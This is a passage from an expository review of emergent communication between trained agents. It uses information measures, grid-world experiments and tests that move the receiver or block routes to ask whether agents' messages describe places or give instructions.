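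One reply is that a representation has directive content only if it is tightly coupled to a particular response. Someone who learns where the umbrella is can fetch it, lend it or leave it alone, so the belief isn't tied to any one act. Artiga rejects this reply. The distinction is still useful for artificial agents, because experimenters can vary what a receiver needs and see whether it uses the same message differently. But a response that varies with the receiver's needs isn't enough to show that the message is purely descriptive. Artiga mentions a rat that presses a lever when a light comes on, but only if it is hungry. The light can lead to either of two behaviours, yet defenders of the theory would still count the rat's representation of it as both descriptive and directive.

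### Information about states and about acts

Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), takes a different approach, based on probabilities. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, explain that for Skyrms the content of a message is a list with one entry per state:

log₂ [P(state | message) / P(state)].

In the first corridor, A raises the probability of "goal at 1" from 1/2 to 1, so its entry is 1. A lowers the probability of "goal at 5" to zero, so its entry is −∞. A similar list for the receiver's acts has 1 for "left" and −∞ for "right". The two lists are the same here, but they can differ in games where several states call for the same act, or where one state calls for different acts on different occasions.

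Shea and colleagues point out that this kind of content doesn't depend on the signal being useful. If the receiver went the wrong way every time, A would carry just as much information about the goal. They therefore define a second kind, *functional content*, which exists only if selection, such as evolution or learning, keeps the code in place. It consists of the states that make it worthwhile for sender and receiver to keep using the signal as they do. They identify these states by comparing the agents' payoffs with what the agents would get if the receiver made the best choice it could without signals. In the corridor, going left after A succeeds only when the goal is at 1, so the functional content of A is that the goal is at 1.

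Functional content excludes correlations that serve no function, but it doesn't separate descriptions from instructions, because it consists only of states. *Signals that make a difference* (Calcott, Pocheville and Griffiths, 2020) criticises Skyrms's measure on different grounds, arguing that it is in tension with how Skyrms talks about signalling networks.

Zollman's own proposal, in *Separating Directives and Assertions Using Simple Signaling Games* (2011), does separate the two by using information about states and acts together. A sender has to make two receivers take different actions. Suppose that there are two doors and room for only one receiver behind each. In state 1 the first receiver should go left and the second right, and in state 2 they should do the opposite. The sender can solve this in two ways:

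- It sends both receivers the same letter, A in state 1 and B in state 2. The first receiver goes left after A, and the second goes right. A identifies the state, but the act depends on who gets the letter, so Zollman counts it as indicative.
- It sends A to whichever receiver should go left and B to the other. A identifies the act, but in either state one of the receivers gets it, so Zollman counts it as imperative.

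Chen's main objection is that the two kinds never occur in the same code, whereas people use both in one language and often mark the difference, as in "the door is closed" and "close the door". The classification also depends on pooling the two receivers. If an analyst records which receiver got each letter, A carries one bit about the state and one bit about the act in both codes. The codes do differ in how a message works across receivers, but no single receiver would notice the difference.

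### Starting from different cells

Varying the receiver's position does for the corridor what the second receiver does in Zollman's game. Suppose that the receiver starts in cell 2 or cell 4, and that the goal is in cell 1, 3 or 5. All six combinations are equally likely. Both agents can see where the receiver is, but only the sender can see the goal. The round ends when the receiver gets there. The direction now depends on both positions:

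| Goal | Receiver starts at 2 | Receiver starts at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | Left | Left |
| Cell 3 | Right | Left |
| Cell 5 | Right | Right |

A direction code has two messages, "left" and "right". Each is correct in three of the six cases, so the code carries 1 bit about direction. Before the message, the goal has an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. After "left", the goal is at 1 with probability 2/3 and at 3 with probability 1/3, which leaves 0.918 bits. By symmetry, "right" leaves the same amount, so the direction code carries 1.585 − 0.918 ≈ 0.667 bits about the goal.

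A place code has three messages, one for each possible goal, and carries all 1.58 bits about the goal. The messages for cells 1 and 5 determine the direction, but the message for cell 3 leaves both directions equally likely unless the receiver's position is known. The remaining entropy of the direction averages 1/3 of a bit, so the place code carries 0.67 bits about direction.

| Information in the messages | Direction code | Place code |
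|---|---|---|
| About direction | 1 bit | 0.67 bits |
| About the goal | 0.67 bits | 1.58 bits |
| About direction, with the goal held fixed | 0.33 bits | 0 |
| About the goal, with direction held fixed | 0 | 0.92 bits |

The first two rows show the asymmetry Zollman was looking for, because each code is perfectly informative about only one variable. The last two rows give a cleaner separation by holding one variable fixed, as with colour and shape earlier. The direction code carries no information about the goal beyond what the direction implies.

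In this example, Zollman's criterion applies to the code as a whole, not to each message. "Goal at 1" identifies both the goal and the direction, so by itself it would be as ambiguous as A was in the first corridor. "Goal at 3" does not indicate direction. But it would be odd to conclude that only one of the three messages describes the world, since they belong to one system and the receiver may process them all the same way.

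### Tests that separate place from action

A record of ordinary rounds is enough to distinguish these two codes because the starting cell varies. If it doesn't vary in training, experimenters have to vary it themselves. They should test the sender and receiver separately, since the two may not treat a message the same way.

The simplest test is to move the receiver and keep the goal where it is. With the goal in cell 3, the experimenter moves the receiver from cell 2 to cell 4 before the sender chooses its message. A sender with a direction code switches from "right" to "left", but a sender with a place code sends the same message as before. To test the receiver, the experimenter makes the same move after the message is sent. A receiver that takes the message as a place goes left to the goal, while one that takes it as a direction continues right to cell 5. The goal has to be in cell 3 because,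 if it were at either end, the best direction would be the same from both cells.

Changing the goal's place without changing its direction from the receiver is also useful. If the receiver stays in cell 2 and the goal moves from cell 3 to cell 5, the message changes only if it encodes place rather than direction.

Neither of these tests can distinguish "go right" from "the goal is somewhere to your right", since both change or stay the same together. For that, one has to block the usual route. Suppose that a long back passage connects cells 1 and 5. The receiver is in cell 2, the goal is in cell 5, and an obstacle appears in cell 3. The goal is still to the right, but the way there is now to the left:

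| Change | "The goal is at ..." | "The goal is to your ..." | "Go ..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the receiver from 2 to 4, with the goal at 3 | Same message | New message | New message |
| Move the goal from 3 to 5, with the receiver at 2 | New message | Same message | Same message |
| Block cell 3, with the receiver at 2 and the goal at 5 | Same message | Same message | New message |

The last row assumes that the sender notices the obstacle and can plan a detour. A sender that has never seen an obstacle might repeat "go right" out of ignorance, so an unchanged message is weak evidence by itself. It's better to show the obstacle only to the receiver. If the receiver takes the detour after the usual message, it must be using the message to work out where the goal is. If it runs into the obstacle, it might be following an instruction or be unable to plan. To test whether it can plan, one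 can let it see the goal directly and check whether it takes the detour.

Honeybees offer a natural version of this test. A returning bee's dance leads other bees to nectar, but Millikan notes that bees ignore a dance that indicates nectar where they have learned there is a large body of water. A bee that treated the dance purely as a flight instruction would presumably set off anyway, so the bees seem to compare the indicated place with what they know. However, they normally start from the hive, where each place corresponds to one flight, so they might have learned only that this flight leads to water. Moving a bee after it has watched the dance would distinguish the two explanations. Millikan also thinks that even a mark on a bee's internal map would both describe and direct if the bee used it only to fly to the marked place.

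Another test keeps the sender's code fixed and trains new receivers with different abilities to make the best use of it. One receiver might be a jumper that has to reach the goal in a single move. It always succeeds with the place code, but with the direction code it can succeed in at most 2/3 of rounds, because "right" could mean either cell 3 or cell 5 when the jumper is in cell 2. Another receiver might walk normally but be unable to tell which cell it is in. It always succeeds with the direction code, but with the place code it has to guess whenever the goal is in cell 3, so it starts in the correct direction in only 5/6 of rounds.

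The best possible scores thus show what information a code makes available, regardless of how the original receiver used it, and they can differ from that receiver's results. In the first corridor, a sender that sees only the goal can report only the goal, while its receiver may have learned only to go left after A. If the experimenter extended the corridor and put the receiver to the left of cell 1, the sender would still send A for a goal at 1, and the receiver would walk away from the goal.

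### Why training may favour instructions

In the second corridor, the direction code works perfectly with 1 bit per message, while the place code uses 1.58 bits. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, found that trained agents tend towards codes that carry little more information than the task requires. For a sender that always gives the same message for the same input, the theoretical limit is

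H(m) ≥ H(l | iᵣ),

where m is the message, l is the correct output and iᵣ is what the receiver can observe for itself. The sender has to supply whatever the receiver still needs in order to choose the correct output.

In one of their games, the sender saw a random eight-digit binary number, and the receiver had to reproduce it. The receiver could already see none, some, or all of the digits. The sender always saw the same kind of input and had 1,024 symbols, so it could have sent the entire number every time. In successful runs, however, the entropy of the messages stayed close to the number of digits the receiver couldn't see.

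The one exception was the version where the receiver could see all eight digits. The messages then carried considerable information, but the receiver didn't use it. Shuffling the messages didn't change its accuracy. Agents are apparently pushed towards simple messages only when communication matters.

A second game comes closer to the choice between describing and instructing. The sender saw pictures of two handwritten digits, and the receiver had to name the pair's class. The researchers divided the hundred possible pairs into 2 to 100 classes, depending on the version of the game. The sender could describe the digits and leave the classification to the receiver, or classify the pair itself and send the class. The entropy of the messages tended to be close to the minimum needed to name the class, which was 1 bit for two classes and 6.6 bits for a hundred. Kharitonov and colleagues infer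 that the sender classified the images itself, which in Lewis's terms means that the sender deliberated.

They also tracked the entropy of the messages during training. It fell towards the minimum when it started above and rose when it started below. So trouble discovering richer codes was not the only reason the agents used simple ones. Kharitonov and colleagues suggest that richer codes are also harder to keep coordinated. The tendency towards the minimum was stronger when the training method made the messages more like discrete symbols.

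No agent moved around in these games, so applying the result to navigation is a prediction. The prediction also depends on whether the sender can see the receiver. In the second corridor, a sender that couldn't see the receiver would need three different messages for perfect success, because cells 1, 3 and 5 require different combinations of directions from the two starting cells. The place code would then be the simplest code that works.

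Instructions can also take more bits than descriptions if they have to cover a whole journey. Suppose there are eight starting points and four goals, all equally likely, with a different route for each of the 32 combinations. Spelling out the route takes 5 bits, but naming the goal takes only 2, provided the receiver knows where it is and can find its own way. If the sender can give a new message at every step, each instruction only has to convey the next move, which takes fewer bits. Training should therefore favour instructions most when the sender sees the receiver and can speak often.

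### Left of what?

Even a purely descriptive code needs a frame of reference. An *allocentric* description locates things relative to the fixed layout of the world, as in "the goal is in cell 3". An *egocentric* description locates them relative to an agent's own body, as in "the goal is one cell to your left". In the second corridor, an egocentric code that also gave the distance would need four messages, for goals one or three cells to the left and one or three to the right. It would carry 1 bit about direction but only 0.92 bits about the goal's cell, so an analyst might mistake it for a set of instructions. For a fixed starting cell, the same code carries the full 1.58 bits about the goal's cell.

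The confusion can be worse if the receiver can turn around. Suppose it starts in cell 3 of the first corridor and is equally likely to face either end, while the sender reports whether the goal is ahead or behind. When the message is "ahead", the goal is in cell 1 half the time and in cell 5 half the time. The messages therefore carry no information about the goal's cell, or about whether the receiver should go towards cell 1 or cell 5, even though the receiver always succeeds. Given the receiver's orientation, they carry 1 bit about each. If two agents face each other, it also matters whose left a message refers to.

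The reference point can also be something other than either agent's body or the fixed layout, such as the sun. As Artiga describes, the angle of the bee's dance relative to gravity corresponds to the direction of the nectar relative to the sun. Because the sun moves, the same flowers require different dances at different times of day. An observer who recorded only the flowers' compass direction would find the code unreliable. Analysts therefore have to describe each state in several reference frames and vary the agents' positions and orientations enough to distinguish the frames.

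### Messages whose meaning depends on where the receiver is

The direction code uses more bits than necessary in the second corridor. A receiver that knows its own cell needs only H(direction | cell) ≈ 0.92 bits, because from each start, two of the three goals lie in the same direction. A code can reach this minimum by using one message for "towards the nearer end" and another for "towards the middle". The first message means left in cell 2 and right in cell 4, and the sender needs it in a third of rounds.

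This code always gets the receiver to the goal, but it carries zero bits about left and right and only 0.25 bits about the goal's cell, so it would look almost meaningless on the usual measures. If the analyst holds the starting cell fixed, the messages carry all 0.92 bits that the receiver needs about direction. The code saves 0.08 bits compared with "left" and "right", which is probably too little to make training more likely to produce it, but the reward doesn't penalize it either.

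Chen's game produces similar codes. A state has three parts, A, B and C, each with two values. The sender sees A and B, the receiver sees C, and a message has two symbols. The best act depends on B alone when A has its first value, and on B and C together when A has its second. In eight of the equilibria with perfect play, one symbol stands for A and the other for B. Chen interprets the symbol for A as a marker for the kind of message. One value of the marker means the receiver can act on the other symbol immediately, as with an imperative. The second value means the receiver has learned a fact about B and still has to check C, as with an indicative.

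The remaining sixteen perfect equilibria work just as well, but one of the two symbols has no constant meaning. In Chen's example, the first symbol still stands for A, but what the second symbol indicates about B reverses when A changes. Of the simulated pairs that reached one of the two kinds of equilibrium, only about a third developed the code in which both symbols have a constant meaning. Chen also acknowledges that one could read the supposed marker as a description of A, which would make the whole message indicative.

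Chen distinguishes imperatives from indicatives by whether the message alone determines the act. In the place code for the second corridor, "goal at 1" and "goal at 5" determine the act, but "goal at 3" does not. By this test alone, the code would contain two imperatives and one indicative, although all its messages name cells. To decide what the code is about, it seems better to ask what stays the same when the receiver moves.

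### One message for a whole journey

The instructions so far have concerned a single direction, but one message can also determine a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation the receiver may encounter. Huttegger cites the drumming of Brutus, the alpha male of a group of chimpanzees in the Taï national park. If Brutus drummed on two trees in succession, the group set off in the direction between them. If he drummed twice on the same tree, the group rested for about an hour. If he drummed twice on one tree and then once on another, the group rested first and then left in the indicated direction. Someone who compared this combined signal only with what the group did next would miss the direction, because the group always rested first.

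Comparing whole courses of behaviour helps, but it brings back the original ambiguity. For a receiver that knows the second corridor, "the goal is at 3" leads to the policy "go right from cells 1 and 2, go left from cells 4 and 5, and stop at 3". Each goal has its own best policy, so a message that names the goal carries the same information as one that selects the policy. Moving the receiver from cell 2 to cell 4 no longer distinguishes the two, because a receiver with a stored list of moves for each message would turn around just like one that knew where the goal was.

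A receiver that follows a stored list of moves and one that knows the goal's location behave differently only in situations the list doesn't cover. If the experimenter blocks a cell, opens the back passage or makes the receiver avoid the goal, the list gives the wrong moves, while the receiver that knows the goal's location can work out new ones. A five-cell corridor needs such a short list that training could easily produce it. A large building with changing obstacles would need a much longer list, so success there in many new situations would be better evidence that the receiver treats the message as being about a place.

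## What do agents say when one guides another through space?

Researchers who train one agent to guide another have rarely tested whether messages refer to places or actions, for example by moving the receiver after the sender has chosen its message. Their experimental designs still rule out some interpretations. If the receiver can start anywhere and the sender can't see it, the sender can't tell it which step to take next. A sender that sees everything and can send a message before every step hardly needs to describe the world. Most of the experiments fall between these two cases, and in several the messages could refer to either places or actions.

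### A fixed starting point

Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020), in *Learning to cooperate*, trained agents in five 5×5 grid worlds with different wall layouts. The sender could see the goal but not where the receiver was, and sent one symbol at the start of each round. The receiver always started in the centre. At each step it saw its own position and the symbol, and moved to a neighbouring cell. Rounds could end at random after any step, so shorter routes earned more reward. Trained pairs did about as well as a single agent that could see the goal.

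To interpret the symbols, Kajić and colleagues placed the goal in each free cell in turn and recorded which symbol the sender chose. With only three or four symbols, cells with the same symbol generally formed regions. In a grid divided into four rooms, the regions matched the rooms, and in a layout called Pong, one of three symbols covered everything to the left of the centre. The researchers also gave the receiver each symbol and traced its preferred moves. In an empty room, when the agents had four symbols, the receiver visited each cell in the symbol's region once before revisiting any.

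In Pong with three symbols, however, the sender used one symbol for the whole left side, but the receiver responded with a fixed route through part of it. The receiver entered the corridor on the left and always turned the same way, so it reached the other half only through random moves. It had no memory, so it couldn't check one half, then go back and check the other.

Adding symbols improved performance up to about four symbols in Pong and eight or nine in the other layouts. These thresholds are close to the smallest number of shortest routes that together pass through every possible goal. In the empty room, for example, eight cells are three steps from the centre. A shortest route can pass through only one of them, so covering them takes at least eight routes, and eight are enough to cover all 24 possible goals. A sender with eight symbols can therefore use one symbol for several goals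 along the same route without lengthening the receiver's journey.

With nine symbols, most covered goals along a shared route. The sender was grouping places by how the receiver gets to them, which makes the symbols look like instructions. Some symbols covered only a single cell, and this became more common as the vocabulary grew. But when the receiver always starts from the centre, even a symbol for a single cell could mean either the place or the route to it, because the journey to that cell is always the same. Kajić and colleagues write of signals that refer to "specific locations and spatial directions", and compare them with the directions a stranger might give a tourist.

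Starting the receiver in a corner would show whether it heads for the region or repeats its usual moves. However, with only 25 cells, it could have memorised a move for each one.

An outsider who only watches the receiver move faces the same ambiguity. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) considers an observer who records a four-bit message, sees the receiver go right, right and up across a grid, and assumes that both agents behave optimally. In an open grid, these moves would be optimal for reaching any cell at least two columns to the right and one row up. Observing rounds that start elsewhere would help to narrow down the possible goals.

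Kajić and colleagues also tried several senders at once, each sending a symbol without knowing what the others had sent. In Pong, with two senders that had two symbols each, one sender distinguished up from down and the other left from right. With five senders, the researchers replaced one sender's symbol with a random one, and performance dropped by 28 to 88 percent. In a few of the pairings with the largest drops, one dominant sender used its two symbols for the two halves of the grid. The largest drops are puzzling, because a random choice between two symbols should match the original half the time, which should limit the loss to 50 percent. Perhaps the researchers drew a new random symbol at every step, which could send the receiver back and forth.

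The number of symbols in a spatial code also depends on the training settings. In *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2022) used a game in which the sender saw the receiver's position and the receiver had to reach a circle in the middle. The goal never moved, so "you are on the left" and "go right" were again the same message. The agents used their symbols less evenly after longer training or with a higher learning rate, and more evenly when the vocabulary was larger. The same was true in a control game that rewarded every move, so the task can't be the whole explanation. Boldt and Mortensen reproduced the pattern with a simple model in which using a symbol makes it more likely to be used again. This feedback, as well as the environment, may therefore be part of the reason a code divides space into a few large regions.

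### One message for every step

A sender that sends a message before every move can dictate the moves. Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019), in *Mastering emergent language*, studied this case in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "put the green box next to the green ball". They first trained a "Guide" to carry out the instructions itself by imitating an expert. Before each action, the Guide had to compress its information into two symbols, each drawn from a set of three, and choose the action from those symbols, so there were nine possible messages. They then paired the Guide with a new "Learner", which observed the room and the instruction directly and also received the Guide's message at every step. Learners with a Guide learned much faster than Learners on their own.

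The messages predicted the next action very well. In the task of putting one object next to another, for instance, the best Guide always took the same action after one of its messages. But the messages also depended on where the target was. In the simplest task, the Guide clearly preferred a particular message when the target was straight ahead, on the left or on the right, and its choices varied more when the target was out of sight.

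A single code can explain both patterns, because an agent with its target on the left usually has to turn left. The design favours instructions, though, because the Guide learned its code by using the messages to choose its own next action and did not need other information about the room. In tasks with several objects, the link between messages and the target's direction was weaker. Mul and colleagues attribute this to greater uncertainty about what to send, but instructions would produce the same result, since other objects sometimes force a detour.

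Guides also helped Learners with tasks that the Guides had not trained on. This doesn't show whether the messages were instructions or descriptions of the environment, because "turn left" and "the target is on your left" are both useful in any room.

Unger and Bruni used the same platform but let the sender see the whole grid and the receiver see only its own cell and the one in front of it. Each message was a string of eight letters. When the sender could speak before every step, one of its three most common messages always made the receiver turn right, and the other two always made it go forward. The receiver never turned left, so it sometimes had to turn right three times instead, but its moves were otherwise nearly optimal for the object's position.

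A receiver that only turns right or goes forward needs at most one bit per step, but the sender used 495 different messages. Many may have been synonyms, and others may have carried information about the object's position that didn't affect the next move. One could test this by comparing messages that lead to the same move. If some are used for nearby objects and others for distant ones, the messages carry information about distance as well as the next move.

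### Speaking to the agents in their own code

Because the Guide's messages were closely linked to actions, Mul and colleagues could try to use the code themselves. They picked the point in training when messages had the greatest causal influence on the Learner's next action, worked out which message went with which action, and sent their own messages in place of the Guide's. Repeating one message four times made the Learner turn on the spot, which they call a "pirouette". A longer sequence made it move in a larger circle, which they call the "waltz".

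They then sent the Learner 500 random messages, each strongly associated with an action. The Learner took the expected action 76 percent of the time in a task with one object and 72 percent in a task with several.

The Learner could see the room for itself, so it didn't always follow the messages. During training, the message and the view had usually favoured the same action, and the Learner could rely on both. When the messages were random, one that usually went with a left turn might arrive when the target was straight ahead, so the message and the view conflicted. The Learner would probably have followed messages even less often at other points in training. On most tasks, their influence declined as the Learner improved and no longer needed help.

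The two percentages lack a baseline. If the expected actions were evenly divided among turning left, turning right and going forward, a Learner that ignored the messages would still take the expected action a third of the time.

The researchers could often predict what a message would make the Learner do, but the experiment doesn't show whether the Learner treated the message as an order or as a report. A Learner that took a message to mean "the target is on your left" would also turn left, and would keep turning if the same message kept coming. The cases where the Learner didn't follow a message are ambiguous too. If they occurred mainly when it could see the target somewhere else, it might have been comparing two pieces of evidence about the target's location or weighing an order against its own plan.

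### One message for a whole journey

Unger and Bruni varied how often the sender could speak, from every step to once in 64 steps, the maximum length of a round. The receiver could learn to find the object even without messages, so they measured how long the search took. With a message at every step, pairs were nearly as fast as a single agent with the sender's view. Pairs were slower when messages were less frequent, and with a message every eight steps they were about as slow as with one every 64.

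They suspect that the sender's feedback was partly responsible. The sender's reward was the receiver's estimate, after getting the message, of how well the rest of the round would go. This estimate is harder to get right when the message has to last for 64 steps, so the sender had less to learn from.

An instruction for a single step is of little use when no other message will follow. At the longest interval, the messages seemed to select rules of behaviour instead. This is what the receiver did after two of the most common ones:

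| Message | With nothing in front | With a wall in front |
|---|---|---|
| Most common | Went forward (100%) | Turned left (100%) |
| Third most common | Went forward (72%), turned right (16%) or turned left (12%) | Turned left (100%) |

The most common message therefore meant roughly "go forward, and turn left at a wall", which takes the receiver around the edge of the room. Unger and Bruni compared this behaviour with where the object tended to be when the sender used the message, and considered it sensible but not optimal. In a six-by-six room, 20 of the 36 cells are next to a wall, so a receiver that follows the edge has a good chance of finding the object.

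The message could equally mean "the object is near a wall". Given that information, a receiver that can see only one cell ahead would have to search in much the same way. Giving the receiver a wider view after training could separate the two readings, although it would then need some further training to use that view.

The number of possible journeys made the other messages hard to interpret. At each step, the receiver can turn left, turn right or go forward, which allows 6,561 sequences after eight steps and about 3 × 10³⁰ after 64. The right sequence also depends on where the receiver starts and which way it faces, and these combine in about 140 ways for each position of the object. The same message can therefore precede many different journeys, so an analyst can't look up which one it stands for.

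Unger and Bruni instead averaged the receiver's actions over whole journeys. This works for a rule as simple as following the wall, but it discards the order of the moves. For the third most common message, the averages show that the receiver sometimes turned right in open space, but not when or why.

### Keeping the goal from the sender

A sender can give useful orders only if it knows what the receiver is trying to achieve. Unger and Bruni therefore showed the instruction, which named the type and colour of the object to find, only to the receiver. If the room contains several objects, the sender doesn't know which one matters, so it should have a reason to describe the surroundings more fully instead of giving the goal's location or a list of actions. They call this the "encyclopedic incentive".

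This is a promising way to encourage description, but they analysed what the messages meant only in a room with one object, where the sender could infer the goal. They also trained agents in a world with a locked door and a distracting object. Even there, the sender could in principle lead the receiver to each object in turn until it reached the right one, without describing anything.

In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021) divided the knowledge in a similar way but let both agents send messages. In realistic simulations of houses, a "navigator" had to find coloured cylinders in a given order. It had a camera and knew which colour came next. An "oracle" had a map showing all the cylinders and the navigator's position and heading, but didn't know which cylinder was the current goal. At each step, the agents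 exchanged two rounds of messages before the navigator moved.

In one version, a message was two numbers, and in another it was two weights, adding up to one, for two "words." Neither kind was discrete, and the researchers could not train the agents successfully with discrete symbols. With three cylinders to find, the pairs found 63 percent of them using the two numbers and 70 percent using the weighted words. A navigator without an oracle found 26 percent, and a single agent with both the map and the camera found 70 percent.

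Patel and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to recover information from the numbers. One probe identified the goal's colour, out of eight, from the navigator's first message 69.7 percent of the time. Another used the oracle's second message to identify which of four 45-degree ranges contained the goal's angle from straight ahead. It was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This message was nearly the same for goals at the same angle to the left or right. The oracle's first message differed between the two sides, and a probe used it to identify the goal's direction, out of eight, 51 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

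In the version with weighted words, the researchers sorted the oracle's second message into three symbols. One mostly meant that the goal was behind the navigator and out of view, another that it was close in front, and the third that it was farther ahead. The navigator's next actions depended on the symbol only slightly:

| Position of the goal | Forward | Turn left | Turn right | Declare the goal found |
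|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, out of view | 43.9% | 24.7% | 30.6% | 0.8% |
| Close in front | 52.2% | 28.7% | 18.8% | 0.3% |
| Farther in front | 63.4% | 18.9% | 17.7% | 0.0% |

If the three symbols are equally common, these percentages mean that a symbol carries only about 0.03 bits of information about the next action. It carries far more about the goal's position. A classifier given that position picked the correct symbol about 89 percent of the time in data where each symbol was equally common, which implies at least 0.97 bits. Patel and colleagues also tested directly whether the oracle's messages conveyed the best next action and found no strong signal.

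So these messages were not orders for the next move, though they could still be orders on a larger scale, such as "turn around". Patel and colleagues describe both "look behind" and "goal is close in front" as "egocentric instructions".

The code is egocentric partly because of the experiment's design. A program rotated and cropped the oracle's map around the navigator, so the oracle always saw the goal relative to the navigator's heading. When the researchers hid the navigator's position and heading from the oracle, the agents failed to learn the task. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether agents would still tend to develop an egocentric code if an allocentric one were just as easy to learn.

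Some evidence also suggests that the oracle used the navigator's messages. With weighted words, the navigator used one symbol for red, white and black and another for the remaining five colours. In rounds with two cylinders, the oracle could work out which was the current goal only if their colours belonged to different groups. When they did, a classifier could predict the oracle's symbol from the current goal's position 84 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when they did not.

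Once the navigator could see the goal, it stopped relying on the oracle, and random messages did not affect its performance. When the researchers placed a false goal in the house without adding it to the oracle's map, the share of goals found fell to 29 percent, so the navigator apparently followed its camera over the messages.

### When neither agent knows what to do

*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment in which neither agent starts with enough information to direct the other. The two agents shared a five-by-five grid, and each could see only the nine cells around itself. In one game, the grid contained two items with different scores. Each agent could see the score of only one item, and both had to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same time. At every step, each agent sent the other one of four symbols.

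In the other game, the items appeared one after the other during the first six steps, while the agents couldn't move. The agents then had to collect the items in order of appearance, but each agent had seen only one item arrive. They could exchange messages only when they were in neighbouring cells, so they could communicate about an arrival only after it had happened.

The agents succeeded in more than 95 percent of rounds. Simple classifiers could recover the items' positions, their scores in the first game and their arrival times in the second from the symbol sequences with better than chance accuracy. Scores and arrival times are facts about the items and don't correspond to any single movement. An agent has to combine what it and its partner have seen to know which item to pick up.

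But an agent could still use its score to decide what order to send. If its item has a score of 222 out of a possible 250, it can be fairly sure that this is the right one and send the equivalent of "come here". A classifier would then recover some information about the score from that order. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues addressed a related problem by testing agents on rounds in which both scores were between 160 and 240. Agents that could send messages but not see each other succeeded in 85 percent of these rounds, compared with 40 percent for agents that could do neither. If each agent could only signal that its item was valuable, its partner would have no basis for choosing between the two. So the messages must have conveyed finer differences, or the agents must have negotiated some other way.

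Agents that could see each other but not send messages succeeded 60 percent of the time. They presumably watched where their partner went, so movement can be a signal in games like this.

A person talking to these agents would also need to know which one they were addressing. Two agents trained only with each other succeeded in 98.7 percent of rounds together, but when one of them played with a copy of itself, the success rate was only 6.5 percent. When three agents were trained together, the rates were 97.7 and 94.4 percent.

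The agents performed poorly in new surroundings. In the game with scores, one obstacle in the middle of the grid lowered success from 96 to 53 percent, and four obstacles lowered it to 5 percent. In the game with arrival times, one obstacle lowered success from 97 to 28 percent. Enlarging the grid to seven by seven reduced success to 64 percent in the first game and 18 percent in the second.

We would expect this if the agents had learned fixed movements for each message instead of treating messages as facts about places. But the messages may not be the cause. The agents may simply have been unable to get around an obstacle, and Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues didn't test that separately.

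### Landmarks instead of directions

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2018) shows the clearest separation of places from movements. The agents moved around a flat space with coloured landmarks. Each had a private goal specifying an action (go to a place, look at it or do nothing), a location, and the agent that should perform the action, which could be a different agent. At each step, an agent could send one of 20 symbols or stay silent. In the main experiments, agents saw the landmarks but not each other.

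Each agent also saw the world rotated by its own random angle. A word for "left" or "top-most" would have been useless, since every listener would have looked in a different direction. The sender couldn't dictate a route either, because it didn't know where the listener was. But all the agents could see the landmarks' colours.

The agents developed separate symbols for the colours of landmarks and the types of action. In larger groups they also had symbols for one another, distinct from those for landmarks. An agent might send the equivalent of "go to, red, blue agent", although the English labels are the researchers' own. The whole message is an instruction, but the symbol for "red" refers to something in the environment, and the listener has to work out how to get there. One part of a message may therefore concern a place while another concerns an action.

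In pairs, the agents usually sent the symbol for "go to" before the symbol for the landmark's colour. The listener started moving towards the midpoint of all the landmarks, then headed for a particular one when the colour arrived. This order saved time and lets an observer see what each symbol contributes to the listener's behaviour.

Mordatch and Abbeel also tested the agents in situations that had not occurred in training. When two landmarks had the colour the sender named, the listener went to the point midway between them. When the researchers added landmarks in unfamiliar colours, the listener never approached them. This behaviour makes sense if the listener uses the symbol to select landmarks by colour, whereas a stored list of movements could hardly produce it.

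The agents had no symbol for a landmark when the environment contained only one, and no symbol for an action when there was only one type, because the context made those symbols unnecessary. An analyst who studied only the messages from a world with one landmark might wrongly conclude that the agents were unable to communicate about places.

Besides rewarding success at the task, Mordatch and Abbeel rewarded agents for correctly guessing each other's goals and penalised large vocabularies. All the agents used the same network. The reward for guessing goals gave senders a direct reason to make their own goals clear. The researchers report that agents "largely" settled on consistent symbols, but they don't give a measure of that consistency.

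When the researchers removed the symbols and let agents see each other, the agents found other ways to communicate. A sender could look at a landmark to show the listener where to go. If the listener couldn't see the sender's gaze, the sender went there and the listener followed. If the listener couldn't see the sender at all, the sender pushed the listener there. A glance at a landmark is as ambiguous as a symbol, since it both indicates a place and gets the listener to go there.

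### Predictions and plans

Researchers can build a way of interpreting messages into the agents. In *Emergent Communication with World Models*, Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020) designed a listener that turns each message into a prediction of its future observations, which may include objects it can't yet see. The listener stores the prediction in memory and uses it to choose its actions, much as it would use a real observation. This design improved success in navigating a grid, and the researchers could display the predictions as images.

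The design treats messages as descriptions, but it doesn't entirely rule out that they are instructions. What the listener will see depends partly on where it goes, so a message that reliably makes it go left also predicts that it will see whatever is on the left.

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, compared a learned code with messages based on the sender's plans. Two agents had to occupy two goals, one each, on a grid where they could see only what was nearby. In one version, each agent sent a single bit, and training determined how the agents used it. In the other, an agent first used its own policy and a simple internal model to imagine its next three steps. It then compressed the result into a message of eight symbols, each with eight possible values. These are the success rates:

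| Grid | No messages | Learned bit | Imagined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The learned code had less capacity than messages about a plan, which can carry 24 bits, but the agents did worse when Hill and colleagues gave it more. With more than one symbol per step, or a symbol with five or more possible values, the agents failed to reach 1 percent success. The researchers think that a larger set of messages makes it harder to learn from a rare reward which message led to it. Kajić and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra symbols helped up to a point, but their sender spoke only once per round and their grid had at most 24 possible goals.

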